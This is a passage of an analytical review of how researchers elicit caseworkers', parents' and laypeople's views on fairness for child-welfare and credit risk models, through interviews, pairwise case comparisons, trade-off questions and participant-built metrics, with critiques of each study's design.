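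Workload was one of the main reasons workers gave for unequal decisions. One worker had 30 cases and thought she could respond properly to about ten. When something dramatic happened in one family, others waited, sometimes for months. A worker who had not seen a family in that time might conclude that she could not be very worried about them. Some of those families had sorted out their problems by then. Of two similar families, one could get an intervention and the other a closed file, depending on what else came in that week.

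The shortage of foster placements had a similar effect. Several workers said they would tolerate more harm at home when the only alternative was an unsuitable placement or a string of short ones. A child with a willing relative could therefore be more likely to enter care than an equally harmed child without one. This matters for any tool that predicts removal, such as the AFST. If placements are scarce in an American county too, its removal records partly reflect which children the agency could place, and a model trained on them will learn some of that pattern. An evaluator who compares error rates across groups would count a child left at home because no placement was available as one who didn't need to be removed.

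Workers also described differences by ethnicity and class. According to one social worker, management told Māori and Pacific families to turn to their relatives for support, while white families who asked for money or services got them. Keddell and Hyslop suggest this may be an unintended result of a policy meant to empower extended families. Some workers found middle-class parents more defensive and more likely to have a lawyer, and were on their guard with them. These parents may leave the system sooner as a result. One respondent said a colleague had listed a family's sleeping on a mattress on the floor as a sign of risk, which someone from a poorer background might not have done.

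Some participants thought that decisions differed mainly because supervisors differed. A county could check this by comparing supervisors' screening decisions on reports with similar scores and allegations. Workers hardly mentioned the formal assessment tools. One supervisor said that nobody at the office used the decision-making tool because it took too long, and often a completed assessment recorded a decision that somebody had already made. In *Networked Decisions*, Keddell and Hyslop grouped the influences on threshold decisions into those from the case, from within the office, from differences between offices, and from outside the organization. Of these, a risk tool has direct access only to what somebody wrote down about the case.

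These interviews have their own biases. The agency's Office of the Chief Social Worker picked the three offices, out of 58, and excluded any with known problems at the time, so the interviews may make the agency's practice look better than it is. But asking people what causes inconsistency encourages them to find a lot of it, as Keddell and Hyslop acknowledge. Much of the harshest criticism was also of colleagues, whom workers described as judgmental or fond of power, and few would say that of themselves to a researcher.

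A few participants rejected the premise that decisions should be consistent. One social worker asked how similar two families can ever be and wondered whether consistency was "just an arbitrary ideal". On this view, some variation between offices is good practice because they serve different communities. That's a reasonable objection to treating every difference as unfair, but it doesn't excuse differences that come from a worker's caseload. The interviews are useful largely because they distinguish these two kinds of difference.

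### A model on the screen

Cheng and colleagues designed their 2021 interviews to move from general talk to opinions a developer could use. They interviewed 12 people individually over video, for about 90 minutes each, and gave each a $30 gift card. Participants shared their screens and thought aloud while exploring predictions based on the AFST. The researchers had turned the score into two classes, high and low risk, and used synthetic cases modelled on the county's data because the real records are sensitive.

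The interface has three views. The case-by-case view shows two reports side by side as cards, each with the model's prediction at the top and the facts behind it below. The similarity view lines up all other reports as dots, from most to least similar to a reference report, and colors them by prediction. Participants can change how much each fact counts toward similarity, which rearranges the dots. If a participant gives race a weight of zero, two reports that differ only in race appear at the same spot. Neighboring dots of different colors then show possible unfair treatment by that participant's own standard of similarity. In the group view, participants pick an attribute, such as race, and a performance measure, such as the false positive rate, and get a bar chart with a sentence explaining it.

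The interview went through these views in a fixed order:

1. The participant compared 14 pairs of cases with the predictions hidden. The early pairs differed in one fact and the later ones in two or more. During this step the researcher also explained unawareness, statistical parity and equalized odds with diagrams, and asked whether a fair algorithm should meet each of them.
2. The participant looked at randomly chosen pairs with the predictions showing and pointed out any unfair treatment.
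3. In the similarity view, the participant ranked the facts by importance and looked for similar cases with different predictions.
4. In the group view, the participant chose which groups to compare and said whether the model treated any of them unfairly.

Hiding the predictions at first was a good idea, because people who have seen a model's answer may drift towards it. It was odd, though, to ask about group criteria in the first step. Cheng and colleagues had meant to ask those questions later but moved them up to save time, so participants gave their opinion of equalized odds from a diagram, before they had seen the model's error rates for any group.

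### Eight people out of twelve

The main result was 66.7% support for equalized odds, 43.3% for statistical parity and 41.7% for unawareness. The last two figures are shares of answers rather than of people. Each participant answered for five attributes: the child's age, the child's gender, the family's race, its use of public assistance, and the gender of the alleged perpetrator. That made 60 answers per criterion, with 26 in favour of statistical parity and 25 in favour of unawareness. In the published version, Cheng and colleagues give a count for public assistance that would raise the unawareness total to 26, so the two criteria may have tied.

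On equalized odds, each participant gave the same answer for all five attributes, so the 66.7% represents 8 of 12 people, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 39% to 86%. That interval assumes a random sample, but the researchers recruited through university departments, parent groups and their own social media.

Support also depended heavily on the attribute, as the counts for three of them show:

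| Supporters among the 12 participants | Unawareness | Statistical parity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's age | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Child's gender | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Family's race | 6 | 6 | 8 |

On race, the focus of most of the public argument, equalized odds had only two more supporters than the next most popular definition. Much of its overall lead comes from the questions about age, because hardly anyone thought a model should ignore whether a child is two or sixteen, or flag both ages equally often. An agency that quoted the overall percentages in a debate about race would be relying largely on answers about age.

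The wording of the questions may also have raised support for equalized odds a little. For that criterion and for statistical parity, "yes" counted as support. For unawareness, the researchers asked whether a fair algorithm should be *aware* of the attribute, so "no" counted as support. People tend to agree with what an interviewer puts to them, which would have lowered the figure for unawareness and raised the other two. Participants also did not all understand the group questions in the same way. The researchers did not ask about calibration or predictive parity, so equalized odds ranked first among only three criteria.

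The choice of participants is a bigger problem. The eight whom Cheng and colleagues call social workers were all students in social work programs, aged 18 to 34, and three had no experience of the job. The other four participants were parents. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not interview parents who had dealt with the child welfare system in Allegheny County. Only one of the 12 participants, a student, was Black, which makes the group a poor match for the families in Allegheny's reports. Six of the eight students and two of the four parents supported equalized odds. The researchers saw no difference between the answers of students and parents, but they could hardly have detected one with such small groups.

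So a county can't learn from the study what its screeners want. The result may not even hold for other members of the public. An earlier crowdsourced study of criminal risk and skin cancer screening, cited by Cheng and colleagues, found that statistical parity came closest to people's idea of fairness. The reasons Cheng and colleagues' participants gave are more useful than the totals.

### Reasons for and against the three criteria

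Several people rejected unawareness because they thought the attribute was related to real danger. One student pointed out that a child too young to talk is at higher risk than a child who can tell somebody. Another said more information is better but admitted it could lead to bias. But one student worried that a model given gender would learn to prioritize girls over boys. A mother wanted race kept out of the predictions but available for reporting disparities. Her suggestion is practical, because an agency that deletes race from its records can't compute any of the group metrics.

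People liked statistical parity as a goal but did not think that a difference in rates proved the model unfair. One student said yes to parity "with an asterisk", because she would expect more high-risk predictions for girls in sexual abuse cases. Others objected that base rates differ, especially by age. A mother thought it would be manipulation to force the numbers to match so that the algorithm "appears to be fair".

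Most supporters of equalized odds wanted the model to be accurate for everyone. But a developer can often equalize error rates only by making the model worse for the group it serves best, and participants generally disliked this. One student opposed equalized odds for that reason. Another supported equalized odds for all five attributes but said in the same interview that accuracy should not go down. A mother was willing to accept lower accuracy. Some of the eight supporters therefore wanted equal error rates but rejected a common way to achieve them, so it would be a mistake to count them as votes for imposing equalized odds on a model.

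The student who opposed equalized odds also wanted to know where the model was less accurate so that people could find out why and improve it, and she feared that enforced equality would hide this. The student who would not give up accuracy said that whether unequal error rates are unfair "depends on why the difference is there". More recent evidence suggests that many people think this way. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026), 85 participants rated three models on a seven-point scale. One model performed at the better-served group's level for both groups, one performed at the average of the two groups' levels for both, and one left the gap as it was. Participants' judgments depended on the size of the gap and on what they thought had caused it. A yes-or-no question about equal error rates doesn't mention the cause, so respondents have to imagine one.

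### Fourteen pairs of cases

For each pair, participants could say that both cases should get the same prediction, that only case A or only case B should count as high risk, that they were not comfortable answering, or that they had no opinion. All 12 participants gave the same answer on only one of the 14 pairs. Those two cases differed in the type of allegation and the age of the alleged perpetrator, and everyone chose the case with the more serious allegation as high risk. In another pair, which differed in race and in previous reports, 11 people chose the family with more reports.

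At least ten people agreed on five of the pairs. In three of those five, the cases differed only in the child's gender, the family's race or the perpetrator's gender, and most people wanted the same prediction for both. When the cases differed only in the child's age, opinion was split: six people would have put the younger child first and five would have treated the two alike. People also disagreed when several differences suggested conflicting priorities. In one such pair, five people chose a younger boy living with two parents, three chose an older girl with a single parent, and four wanted the same prediction for both.

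Cheng and colleagues concluded that there was little agreement in most scenarios. Their own counts look less bleak. A majority gave the same answer on 11 of the 14 pairs, and at least nine of the 12 people agreed on eight. Unanimity is a demanding standard even for people who see things in much the same way. If each person independently had a 90% chance of giving the prevailing answer, the chance that all 12 would give it is

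0.9¹² ≈ 0.28

so only about four pairs in 14 would be unanimous. The five pairs with strong agreement are also fairly easy ones, and a hotline doesn't need help in deciding that a more serious allegation comes first. The disagreements over age and family structure are more informative, because a screener meets those combinations all the time.

The pairs also exposed a tension in participants' views of race. At least ten wanted the same prediction for two families who differed only in race, which is what unawareness guarantees, yet only six supported unawareness for race. If the other six all wanted a model that takes race into account, at least four people wanted both that model and the same prediction for the two families. These opinions can be consistent, because a model could use race to adjust a score slightly without moving a family from low to high risk. But I think it's more likely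 that people think differently about two families on a screen than about a policy for thousands of families.

 A researcher who notices such a pair of answers can put them side by side and ask the participant to explain.

Participants compared pairs in two ways. Some built a story from the facts on the cards and filled the gaps by guessing, for instance, whether a babysitter had stopped paying attention or somebody had hit the child. Others compared the cases one difference at a time. One student thought that race favoured putting case B first, while public assistance and the family's economic situation favoured case A, and so chose case A by two to one. This is close to how a simple points system works, and people found it hard to use any other method when a pair had many differences. Cheng and colleagues suggest that developers could use such answers as constraints when they retrain a model.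 A two-to-one tally seems a weak basis for a constraint unless the participant would give the same answer after hearing more about the family.

### Five ideas of fairness

The answers in California, New Zealand and the 2021 interviews reflect at least five different ideas of what fairness requires, and one person often held several of them.

*Equal treatment* means that families in the same situation get the same response. The student who saw two cases that differed only in race said that race "holds a lot of social meaning in America", and gave both the same priority to make sure that the model treated the two races equally. The New Zealand social worker who complained of double standards likewise wanted the Māori and Pacific families to get the same help, because they were at least as poor. This standard depends on what counts as the same situation, and participants disagreed about how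 age affects that.

*Equal accuracy* means that the tool should be equally reliable for each group. A student with no job experience said that the ideal was 100% accuracy, but that if they had to choose, they would want accuracy to be equal between groups. Cheng and colleagues matched this idea to equalized odds, but the match is loose. In the invented group A, the tool was right about 75 of 100 children and missed 10 of the 40 whom courts later removed. Suppose that in group B it is also right about 75 of 100, but misses 15 of the 20 removed children and wrongly flags 10 of the other 80. Overall accuracy is equal, but the tool misses 25% of the removed children in group A and 75% in group B, and few people who ask for equal accuracy would be happy with that.

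*Priority to the worst off* allows the tool to serve the groups in most danger better than others. One student wanted high and equal accuracy for all, but if that was impossible, she wanted the model to be most accurate for the most abused group. For example, she said that if Hispanic girls suffered the most abuse, the model should be more accurate for them than for white boys. She also wanted higher accuracy for larger groups, to help as many children as possible. These two aims conflict when the group in most danger is small, and a developer would need to know which one she would give up.

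Under *correction of past injustice*, fairness depends on how a group came to be where it is. One student wanted the model to know a family's race so that it could cancel out racial bias. Another said that people of color had always been disproportionately affected, and that the model should put them first because such systems ought to help those who need help. But in these interviews, putting a family first meant classifying it as high risk, which at a real hotline leads to a visit from an investigator. Correcting past injustice might mean raising the scores of Black families if a visit is mainly a help, but it means lowering them if a visit is mainly a burden. The mother who wanted race left out shared the first student's concern about racial bias but drew the opposite conclusion, because she feared that including race would make room for systemic racism. An interviewer should find out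 whether people see a visit as a help or a burden before asking them about race.

*Fidelity to evidence* means that predictions should follow the facts, even if the results differ between groups. One student thought that high-risk predictions should match demographic data on who is being abused, so a model should flag male perpetrators more often. Another would include only the factors that research had linked to the outcome. But the data come from the child welfare system itself. The first student knew that the figures might over-represent some populations but still thought they were the best guide available. A third student, who was more sceptical, argued that older children may be reported more often without suffering more abuse, because more adults see them at school. The New Zealand workers' account of placements supports her view, since it suggests that even a removal depends on more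 than what happened to the child.

The California definition of fairness, equitable outcomes for families in different circumstances, could be grouped with giving priority to the worst off or with correcting past injustice. It fits badly with equal treatment if that means giving everyone the same response.

### What each procedure misses

Open interviews can reveal unfairness that no comparison of predictions would. A bar chart of error rates does not show that one family waited four months because its social worker had 30 cases, or that a manager paid for one family's support and sent another to its relatives. Participants at the screen were also limited to the facts on the cards. One student noted that public assistance could be a sign of trouble or a source of protection, depending on why the family needed it, but the card did not give the reason. Cheng and colleagues did let people say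 they were uncomfortable with using an algorithm at all, but spending an hour and a half inspecting one encourages people to suggest ways to fix it.

In open interviews, people can say what they want without considering what they would have to give up for it. None of the four California questions required a worker to choose between a needless visit and a missed child, and the New Zealand researchers asked about thresholds without asking how many mistakes of each kind would be acceptable. On screen, people have to respond to particular cases and to rules that conflict. Their responses showed that supporters of equal error rates disagreed about lowering accuracy, a disagreement that might never have emerged in a focus group.

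A county could use both procedures with the same 12 screeners. The open groups would come first, before anyone has seen a chart, and the researcher would collect the difficult cases the screeners describe. Each screener would then spend 90 minutes at a screen with synthetic versions of those cases, for a total of 18 hours of staff time. The researcher should ask about group criteria after the group view, once the screeners have seen actual error rates, and should ask about needless visits and missed children separately. Some of the cards could also include the investigator's current caseload or whether a foster placement is available. If a screener's answer changes with the caseload, the researcher can ask whether the screener thinks it should.

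## Comparisons, trade-off questions and metrics that participants build

A screener may say in an interview that two families deserve the same treatment. Before a developer can use that remark, someone has to turn it into a rule or a number, and may get it wrong. Several research groups have tried to shorten that step by asking for answers that already have a mathematical form. Participants compare two cases, choose between two sets of error figures, or pick and build the metrics themselves.

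### Which of two reports should rank higher

Individual fairness depends on a measure of how similar two cases are, and few people could write one down. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) proposes asking experts which people deserve the same treatment, using only a small sample of cases. This should be much easier than writing down a measure. *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (Jung, Kearns and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to train a model on such judgments.

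A participant sees the records of two people, A and B, and picks one of four answers: both must get the same outcome, A's outcome must be at least as good as B's, B's must be at least as good as A's, or fairness requires nothing here. Jung and colleagues deliberately don't ask what outcome A should get, because they take fairness to be about how people fare relative to one another. They cite a remark attributed to Sidney Morgenbesser after the Columbia University protests of the 1960s, that it was unjust for the police to hit him without provocation but not unfair, because they were hitting everyone else too.

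At a hotline, "at least as good" is ambiguous, since a visit can be a help or a burden, so it's safer to ask which report should rank higher for a visit. Suppose a screener says that report B, about a four-year-old alone at night, should rank at least as high as report A, about a nine-year-old. The constraint on the model is

P(flag A) − P(flag B) ≤ γ + α

Here γ is a tolerance that applies to every pair, and α is the extra violation allowed for this pair. If the tool flags A with probability 0.70 and B with probability 0.45, the gap is 0.25. With γ at 0.10, α has to be at least 0.15. A further constraint limits the extra violations over all pairs:

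(1/m) · Σ w · α ≤ η

where m is the number of orderings that the researcher asked about and w is the share of participants who wanted that particular ordering. If 6 of 12 screeners wanted B to rank at least as high as A, the pair adds 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 to the sum. An answer of "treat them alike" counts as two constraints, one in each direction. With η at zero, no pair that anybody constrained may exceed γ.

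The software trains the model by repeatedly fitting a classifier and raising the penalty on the pairs whose ordering that classifier breaks. The result is a mixture of all these classifiers, and P(flag A) is the share of them that flag report A. A county would probably want to display that share as a score, because picking one classifier at random for each report could give two identical reports different answers.

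Jung and colleagues prove that the mixture's error is close to the lowest any such mixture could achieve under the constraints, and that its violations exceed the permitted level by only a small margin. More rounds of fitting shrink both gaps. The proof assumes that the software can solve the problem of fitting a classifier when some mistakes count more than others, which is hard in the worst case but usually manageable in practice. They also prove that, with enough data, the average violation on new pairs will be close to the average on the pairs that participants judged.

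That last guarantee requires pairs drawn at random, so a county that follows the sensible advice to ask about difficult cases can't rely on it. The accuracy guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because the lowest error under the constraints may still be very high. Even a tool that flags every report satisfies any set of pairwise constraints.

Some participants' answers did push the error that high. Jung and colleagues recruited 43 undergraduates and showed each of them 50 random pairs of defendants, drawn from 5,829 in Broward County, Florida, whom the COMPAS tool had scored for risk of reoffending. The students saw the defendants' age, sex, race, charge and criminal history, but not whether they had reoffended. They said only whether the two defendants in a pair should get equal predictions, so the study didn't test the "at least as good" answers. Their answers produced 1,432 constraints.

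For some students, the researchers could satisfy the constraints much better with only slightly more error. For others, each gain in fairness reduced accuracy about as much as replacing some of the predictions with random guesses. The error ranged from 32% with no constraints to 50%. Models for students who set more constraints tended to have more error (a correlation of 0.69), but the error still differed by nearly 8 percentage points between students who set about 16 each. The pooled constraints were easier to satisfy. A model could match the lowest error while violating them by about 25% on average, which suggests that only a minority of the answers were hard to satisfy. Enforcing the students' answers also tended to narrow the gap in false positive rates between Black and White defendants.

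These figures come from the same data that trained the models. Jung and colleagues also warn that the students were not people whom COMPAS affects. Among the studies here, the closest trial in child welfare is the 2021 interface study by Cheng and colleagues. Its participants compared pairs of reports, but their answers were never used in a model.

### How many needless visits for one missed child

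Pairwise constraints control how the tool orders cases, but they don't determine how many reports it should flag, which depends on how bad a missed child is compared with a needless visit. Most screeners would struggle to put a number on that, but they may well be able to say which of two tools they prefer. Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, use a series of such choices to work out the weights behind them.

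Let v be the weight on a missed child and 1 − v the weight on a needless visit, with v somewhere between 0 and 1. Suppose tool B misses M fewer children than tool A but causes N more needless visits. A person with weight v should prefer B if v · M is greater than (1 − v) · N, and the two tools are equally good when

v = N / (M + N)

The researcher can choose N to put this break-even point in the middle of the range that is still possible, so that either answer rules out half of it. In the invented example below, tool A misses 40 children per 1,000 reports and causes 100 needless visits. Tool B always misses 25 children, but the number of needless visits it causes changes with each question.

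| Question | Needless visits with B | Extra visits per child no longer missed | Screener picks | Range left for v | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 1 | B | 0.5 to 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 145 | 3 | B | 0.75 to 1 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 205 | 7 | A | 0.75 to 0.875 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 165 | 4.3 | B | 0.8125 to 0.875 | 1/16 |
| 5 | 181 | 5.4 | A | 0.8125 to 0.84375 | 1/32 |

After five questions, the researcher knows that this screener would accept 4.3 needless visits to avoid missing one child, but not 5.4. If p is the chance that the outcome occurs, flagging a report is worthwhile when v · p is at least (1 − v) · (1 − p), which simplifies to p ≥ 1 − v. This screener would therefore want the tool's threshold for flagging reports to be somewhere between 16% and 19%.

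A screener who picked B every time would end up with v between 31/32 and 1, which means accepting at least 31 needless visits per child, but the true figure could be 40 or 4,000. This imprecision matters a good deal for child protection, because many people might answer this way if they picture a death. It would be better to halve the range of ratios than the range of v, starting with something like 1, 10 and 100 visits per child. Somebody who misreads the first question also lands in the wrong half of the range, and no later answer can correct the mistake.

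The published procedure is slower. The researcher takes five tools spaced evenly along the range of thresholds, asks the participant to compare each with its neighbour, and keeps the half of the range around the favourite. Each halving takes four comparisons, so narrowing the range to 1/32 of its original size takes 20. The advantage is that every option is a set of errors that a real model would make, whereas the invented tool B may be impossible to build.

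Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, ran the first trial of metric elicitation with people. Ten participants aged 25 to 28 chose between pairs of cancer tests over a video call, for the simple case with one weight and no groups. Their answers implied that a missed cancer was between about 1.8 and 31 times as bad as a false alarm, with six of the ten between 6 and 7. Each participant then answered 15 random comparisons, and for nine of the ten participants, the weight recovered from their earlier answers predicted more than 85% of these choices. A rule such as "always prefer the test that misses fewer cancers" might have done nearly as well, and Ali and colleagues concede that they had no baseline.

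The follow-up interviews support the method better. All ten participants knew which mistake was worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. They agreed that comparing was easier than naming a ratio. They also wanted to see percentages within each true outcome and a description of how each mistake harms a patient. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) recommends presenting errors as counts out of a large number of cases, because small totals make similar tests look identical. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) describes a ten-person study of this kind as preliminary, meant mainly to check that the workflow runs.

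Comparing error rates as percentages can hide how many people a percentage point represents. If courts later remove 100 of 1,000 children, one percentage point of the false negative rate is one missed child, while one point of the false positive rate is nine families. A screener who weights the two rates equally therefore accepts nine needless visits to avoid missing one child, perhaps without noticing.

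### Adding the gap between groups

So far the questions ignore race. In the version for two groups, Hiranandani and colleagues assume that a person judges a tool by a cost of this form:

cost = (1 − λ) · (a₁ · FNR + a₂ · FPR) + λ · (b₁ · gap in FNR + b₂ · gap in FPR)

FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. The a weights set the relative importance of the two kinds of error, the b weights set the relative importance of the two kinds of gap between groups, and λ sets how much the gaps matter relative to the errors. A person who cares only about equalized odds has a λ of 1.

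The researcher finds the weights one set at a time:

1. For the a weights, every tool on offer treats both groups identically, so the gaps are zero and only the errors can affect the choice.
2. For the b weights, one group's error rates vary while the other group gets a tool that flags everybody, and later one that flags nobody.
3. For λ, one group gets coin-toss predictions, while the other gets a tool whose error rates are as high as a coin toss's or higher.

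These steps are mathematically convenient, but it's hard to imagine asking a hotline screener to do the last two. A screener asked to choose between two tools that both flag every Black child may reasonably refuse. The number of questions is also a problem. At the precision Hiranandani and colleagues used in their simulations, their formulas give about 550 comparisons for two groups, or about 170 without the repeated passes that a yes-or-no outcome doesn't need.

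They tested the group version only on simulated respondents, which were computer programs with randomly chosen weights, and it recovered those weights closely. On four real datasets, the recovered metrics also ranked 100 classifiers almost exactly as the true ones did, and better than standard metrics such as accuracy. The theory allows for mistakes only when the respondent finds two options nearly equal, so it doesn't cover people who get tired or change their minds halfway through.

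A county could get some of the benefit with far fewer questions. It could settle v first, then ask screeners to choose between two plausible tools, one with a smaller racial gap and the other with fewer errors overall. The answers to five such questions would show roughly how much overall error a screener would accept to close the gap, though without a mathematical guarantee.

### One metric for gender, another for the telephone

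In both methods so far, participants don't see the metrics. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) taught eight metrics to people with no background in AI. The participants considered a model that rates loan applicants' credit as good or bad, trained on a widely used German dataset with 20 facts about each person. Each participant worked individually with a researcher for nearly two hours. They chose and ranked the facts they did not want the model to discriminate on, picked a metric for each, and set the largest deviation they would tolerate. They could then revise the ranking.

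The 26 people in the analysis produced 128 pairings of a fact with a metric, and each picked six facts on average. Gender, foreign-worker status and age came up most often, but 15 people also wanted to protect applicants without a registered telephone, and 12 wanted protection based on number of dependents. Twenty of the 26 used different metrics for different facts. For foreign-worker status, participants often chose equalized odds to protect both good and bad payers. For number of dependents, some preferred to compare only people who were alike in other relevant ways, such as savings.

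No participant chose statistical parity. Participants chose counterfactual fairness most often, 31 times. In this study, it meant that the prediction stays the same if one fact about a person changes and everything else is held fixed. This is very close to unawareness, but a model may use the fact a little as long as no prediction changes. Another 28 choices were metrics that participants defined themselves, mostly by combining existing ones.

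Participants set strict tolerances. For the most common pairings, the averages ran from 3.2% to 6%, compared with the 10% or 20% that developers often allow. These numbers deserve some scepticism because a 5% limit on flipped predictions is a different demand from a 5% limit on the gap between two groups, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. Participants also didn't have to say how much accuracy they would give up for stricter limits. The test data covered only 200 applicants, so even with two groups of equal size, a 3-point gap in approval rates could easily arise by chance.

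### Forty-seven criteria from 18 people

In a companion study, *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026), 18 people worked with the same credit data in sessions of about 95 minutes. Before seeing any metric, they explained what fairness meant to them. They then looked at cards describing the eight metrics and used a computer tool to turn their ideas into criteria. They could apply an existing metric, combine several, write a new probability formula from menus, or set rules about the facts that the model uses, and the tool showed at once whether the model met their criteria.

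| How participants made the criterion | Criteria | People |
|---|---|---|
| Applied an existing metric | 15 | 8 |
| Combined existing metrics | 8 | 6 |
| Created a new metric for outcomes | 6 | 5 |
| Created a new procedural rule | 18 | 12 |

The procedural rules concern how the model reaches a prediction, whatever the results. Ten of the 18 said that certain facts must stay out of the model altogether. One participant, for example, excluded gender, foreign-worker status and telephone registration. The other eight set conditions on how much a fact may count. One of these required that savings and credit history have some weight, that gender and age have none, and that credit history outweigh everything else:

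w(history) ≠ 0, w(savings) ≠ 0, w(gender) = w(age) = 0, and w(history) > w(f) for every other fact f

In a model that only adds up weighted facts, giving a fact a weight of zero has the same effect as leaving it out. Several participants saw a difference, though, and an interviewer might ask what they thought the model would still do with a zero-weighted fact.

Three of the six outcome metrics labelled as new were the false negative rate, a standard measure that was not on the cards. Here it is the share of good payers whom the model rejects. It's encouraging that participants arrived at it unprompted. The other three narrowed the comparison to a particular set of applicants. For example, one participant wanted foreign and non-foreign workers who had bad credit and short loans to have the same chance of a favourable rating.

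Participants averaged 88.9 out of 100 on a test of the concepts afterwards. They rated their overall workload at 7 on a 21-point scale, although they found the task mentally demanding. They also had a lot of help, including from researchers who wrote code during the session for about 13 of the 47 criteria. The tool couldn't express these criteria, which either excluded facts or used overall error rates. Each of the eight combined criteria required all its parts to hold at once, which may be impossible for some combinations. Ranking or weighting several metrics is a separate problem that arises whenever people disagree.

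### Were the child-welfare answers really more uniform?

Luo, Nakao and colleagues note that their participants switched metrics from one fact to the next, while those of Cheng and colleagues mostly gave the same answer for all five attributes. It would be useful to know whether people are this consistent about child welfare, because if they are, a county could use one metric throughout.

The contrast is weaker than it looks. Cheng and colleagues report that participants answered 87.8% of the questions about a criterion the same way across attributes. But at least three of any five yes-or-no answers must match, so tossing a coin would produce about 69% agreement on average. The figure also includes equalized odds, on which nobody changed their answer. Agreement on the other two criteria, unawareness and statistical parity, is about 82%. Participants changed their answers when they saw a reason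 to, particularly for the child's age.

Participants in the two studies also had different tasks. Cheng and colleagues asked for a yes or no on each of three criteria, so a person could approve all three for every attribute. Luo, Nakao and colleagues gave people about 55 minutes to pick from eight metrics or invent one, for attributes as different as gender and telephone registration. With more options and more time, their participants had more room to differ.

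Even the popularity of criteria is hard to compare. Unawareness came last in the child-welfare interviews, by a small margin. It could not appear in the credit study because the researchers excluded answers about which facts the model should use. This removed four of the 30 recruits and some answers from three others. In the companion study, which allowed such answers, excluding facts was the most common kind of new criterion. The credit participants liked counterfactual fairness, which suggests that they might have chosen unawareness more often if it had been on the list.

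A county therefore shouldn't assume that one metric will suit every attribute. Asking screeners separately about race, the child's age and public assistance adds only a few minutes.

### What would have to change for casework

None of these studies recruited working hotline staff. The closest participants were the five social-work students with job experience who compared pairs for Cheng and colleagues. Ten people have answered the trade-off questions, none of them for a child-welfare tool, and only potential loan applicants have done the exercises in choosing and building metrics.

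Unlike a hotline, the credit studies had a recorded outcome that most people would accept as the thing to predict. In Allegheny's data, a "missed child" would be a child whose report the tool did not flag and whom a court later removed. A "needless visit" would include every visit without a later removal, even if the family got help with child care. Screeners who choose between tools on those figures may be weighing something quite different from what they have in mind. The researcher should at least split the visits into those that ended with nothing, those that led to services and those that led to removal, and say that the count leaves out undetected harm.

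When participants compare two cases, each case should include only a few facts. Participants in the 2021 study felt overloaded when two reports differed in many ways, and version 2 of the AFST used 126 variables. Cards with six or seven facts would be manageable, but the researcher then has to say what screeners should assume about the facts left out. Otherwise, screeners will make different assumptions, for example about whether a grandmother lives next door.

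Counterfactual questions also need care. It makes sense to ask whether a loan decision should change if the applicant had a telephone, but in child welfare, changing one fact can change what the others mean. If the allegation is "left alone every evening", changing the child's age from four to fourteen turns a worrying report into an ordinary one, and the tool would be at fault if its score stayed the same. A screener's rule that past reports must count for less than the current allegation is hard to apply to single variables. When a model contains dozens of overlapping variables, such as several counts of earlier reports, the weight on each depends on which others are included, so the rule would have to apply to whole groups of them.

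The methods also differ in how long they take and what a county gets from them. The comparison times below are estimates that assume about a minute per question.

| Method | Time per person | Skill needed | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | About 50 minutes for 50 pairs | Participants need only know the work; a developer must be able to retrain the model | Constraints on how the model orders cases |
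| Trade-off questions, one weight | 5 to 20 minutes, plus an explanation of the errors | Participants must be able to read counts of errors | A weight on missed children, and from it a threshold |
| Trade-off questions with two groups | About 9 hours as published, or 3 without the repeated passes | As above, plus patience with unrealistic tools | Weights on errors, on gaps and on the balance between them |
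| Choosing a metric for each attribute | About 110 minutes | Participants must learn eight metrics, with a researcher present | A ranked list of attributes, each with a metric and a tolerance |
| Building criteria | About 95 minutes | As above, and the researcher must be able to write code on the spot | Formulas for outcomes and rules about what the model may use |

If a unit can spare each screener for only half an hour, the questions about a single weight seem like the best choice. Twelve screeners would need six hours in all, and the county has to set a threshold anyway. The county should also ask parents the same questions, because their answers about needless visits carry more authority than the screeners' do.

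## Checking the answers against understanding and conduct

A county that sets a threshold from twelve screeners' answers assumes that the screeners understood the questions and would stand by their answers when a real report comes in. Studies that tested people's understanding found a lot of confusion. Records of real decisions are harder to interpret because they mostly show what a whole hotline did and provide little evidence of what any one screener believes.

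### One question, several meanings

In the 2021 interviews, Cheng and colleagues asked whether a fair algorithm should flag equal proportions of each group as high risk. One father called the question "weird". He thought a fair tool could flag groups at equal rates but did not have to. He worried that "no" would sound as if he wanted the rates to differ, but he gave that answer because he took the question to be about whether equal rates are necessary for fairness.

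A student said she would like to see similar rates but didn't mind if they differed a little. Cheng and colleagues classify her as treating equal rates as a sufficient condition, meaning that any tool with equal rates is fair. They seem to read too much into her answer, since nothing she said suggests she would approve of a tool that flagged 40% of each group at random. She may only have meant that equal rates are desirable.

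Other participants thought the question was whether someone should force the rates to match. The mother who called this manipulation, the father, and a student who feared that the algorithm would be "focused on meeting a number" all said no for all five attributes. They gave 15 of the 34 answers that did not support statistical parity, and the father and the student were also two of the four people who opposed equalized odds. If the researchers had asked about equal rates that arise without forcing, and all three had said yes, support for statistical parity would have risen from 43% to 68%, and support for equalized odds from eight people to ten. Probably not all three would have switched, since the mother also thought parity was arbitrary, but the published percentages could easily have been different.

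A better version would give some numbers and ask about each meaning separately. For false positives and race, it could read:

> Among families whose children are still at home two years after the report, the tool flagged 30 of every 100 Black families and 20 of every 100 White families. Is that difference enough to make the tool unfair, or would you need to know why it exists? If the tool instead flagged 25 of every 100 families in both groups, could it still be unfair to one group? Suppose the developers can make the numbers equal only by flagging 30 of every 100 White families too. Should the county require that?

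A screener could answer "I'd need to know why", "yes" and "no" without contradiction. The county would then treat a gap as a reason to investigate rather than order developers to close it whatever the consequences. In the original yes-or-no format, the same screener might have given either answer. A separate set of questions is needed about missed children, because people may accept a difference in one kind of error and reject it in the other.

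### Mistakes, and pairs that are too hard to compare

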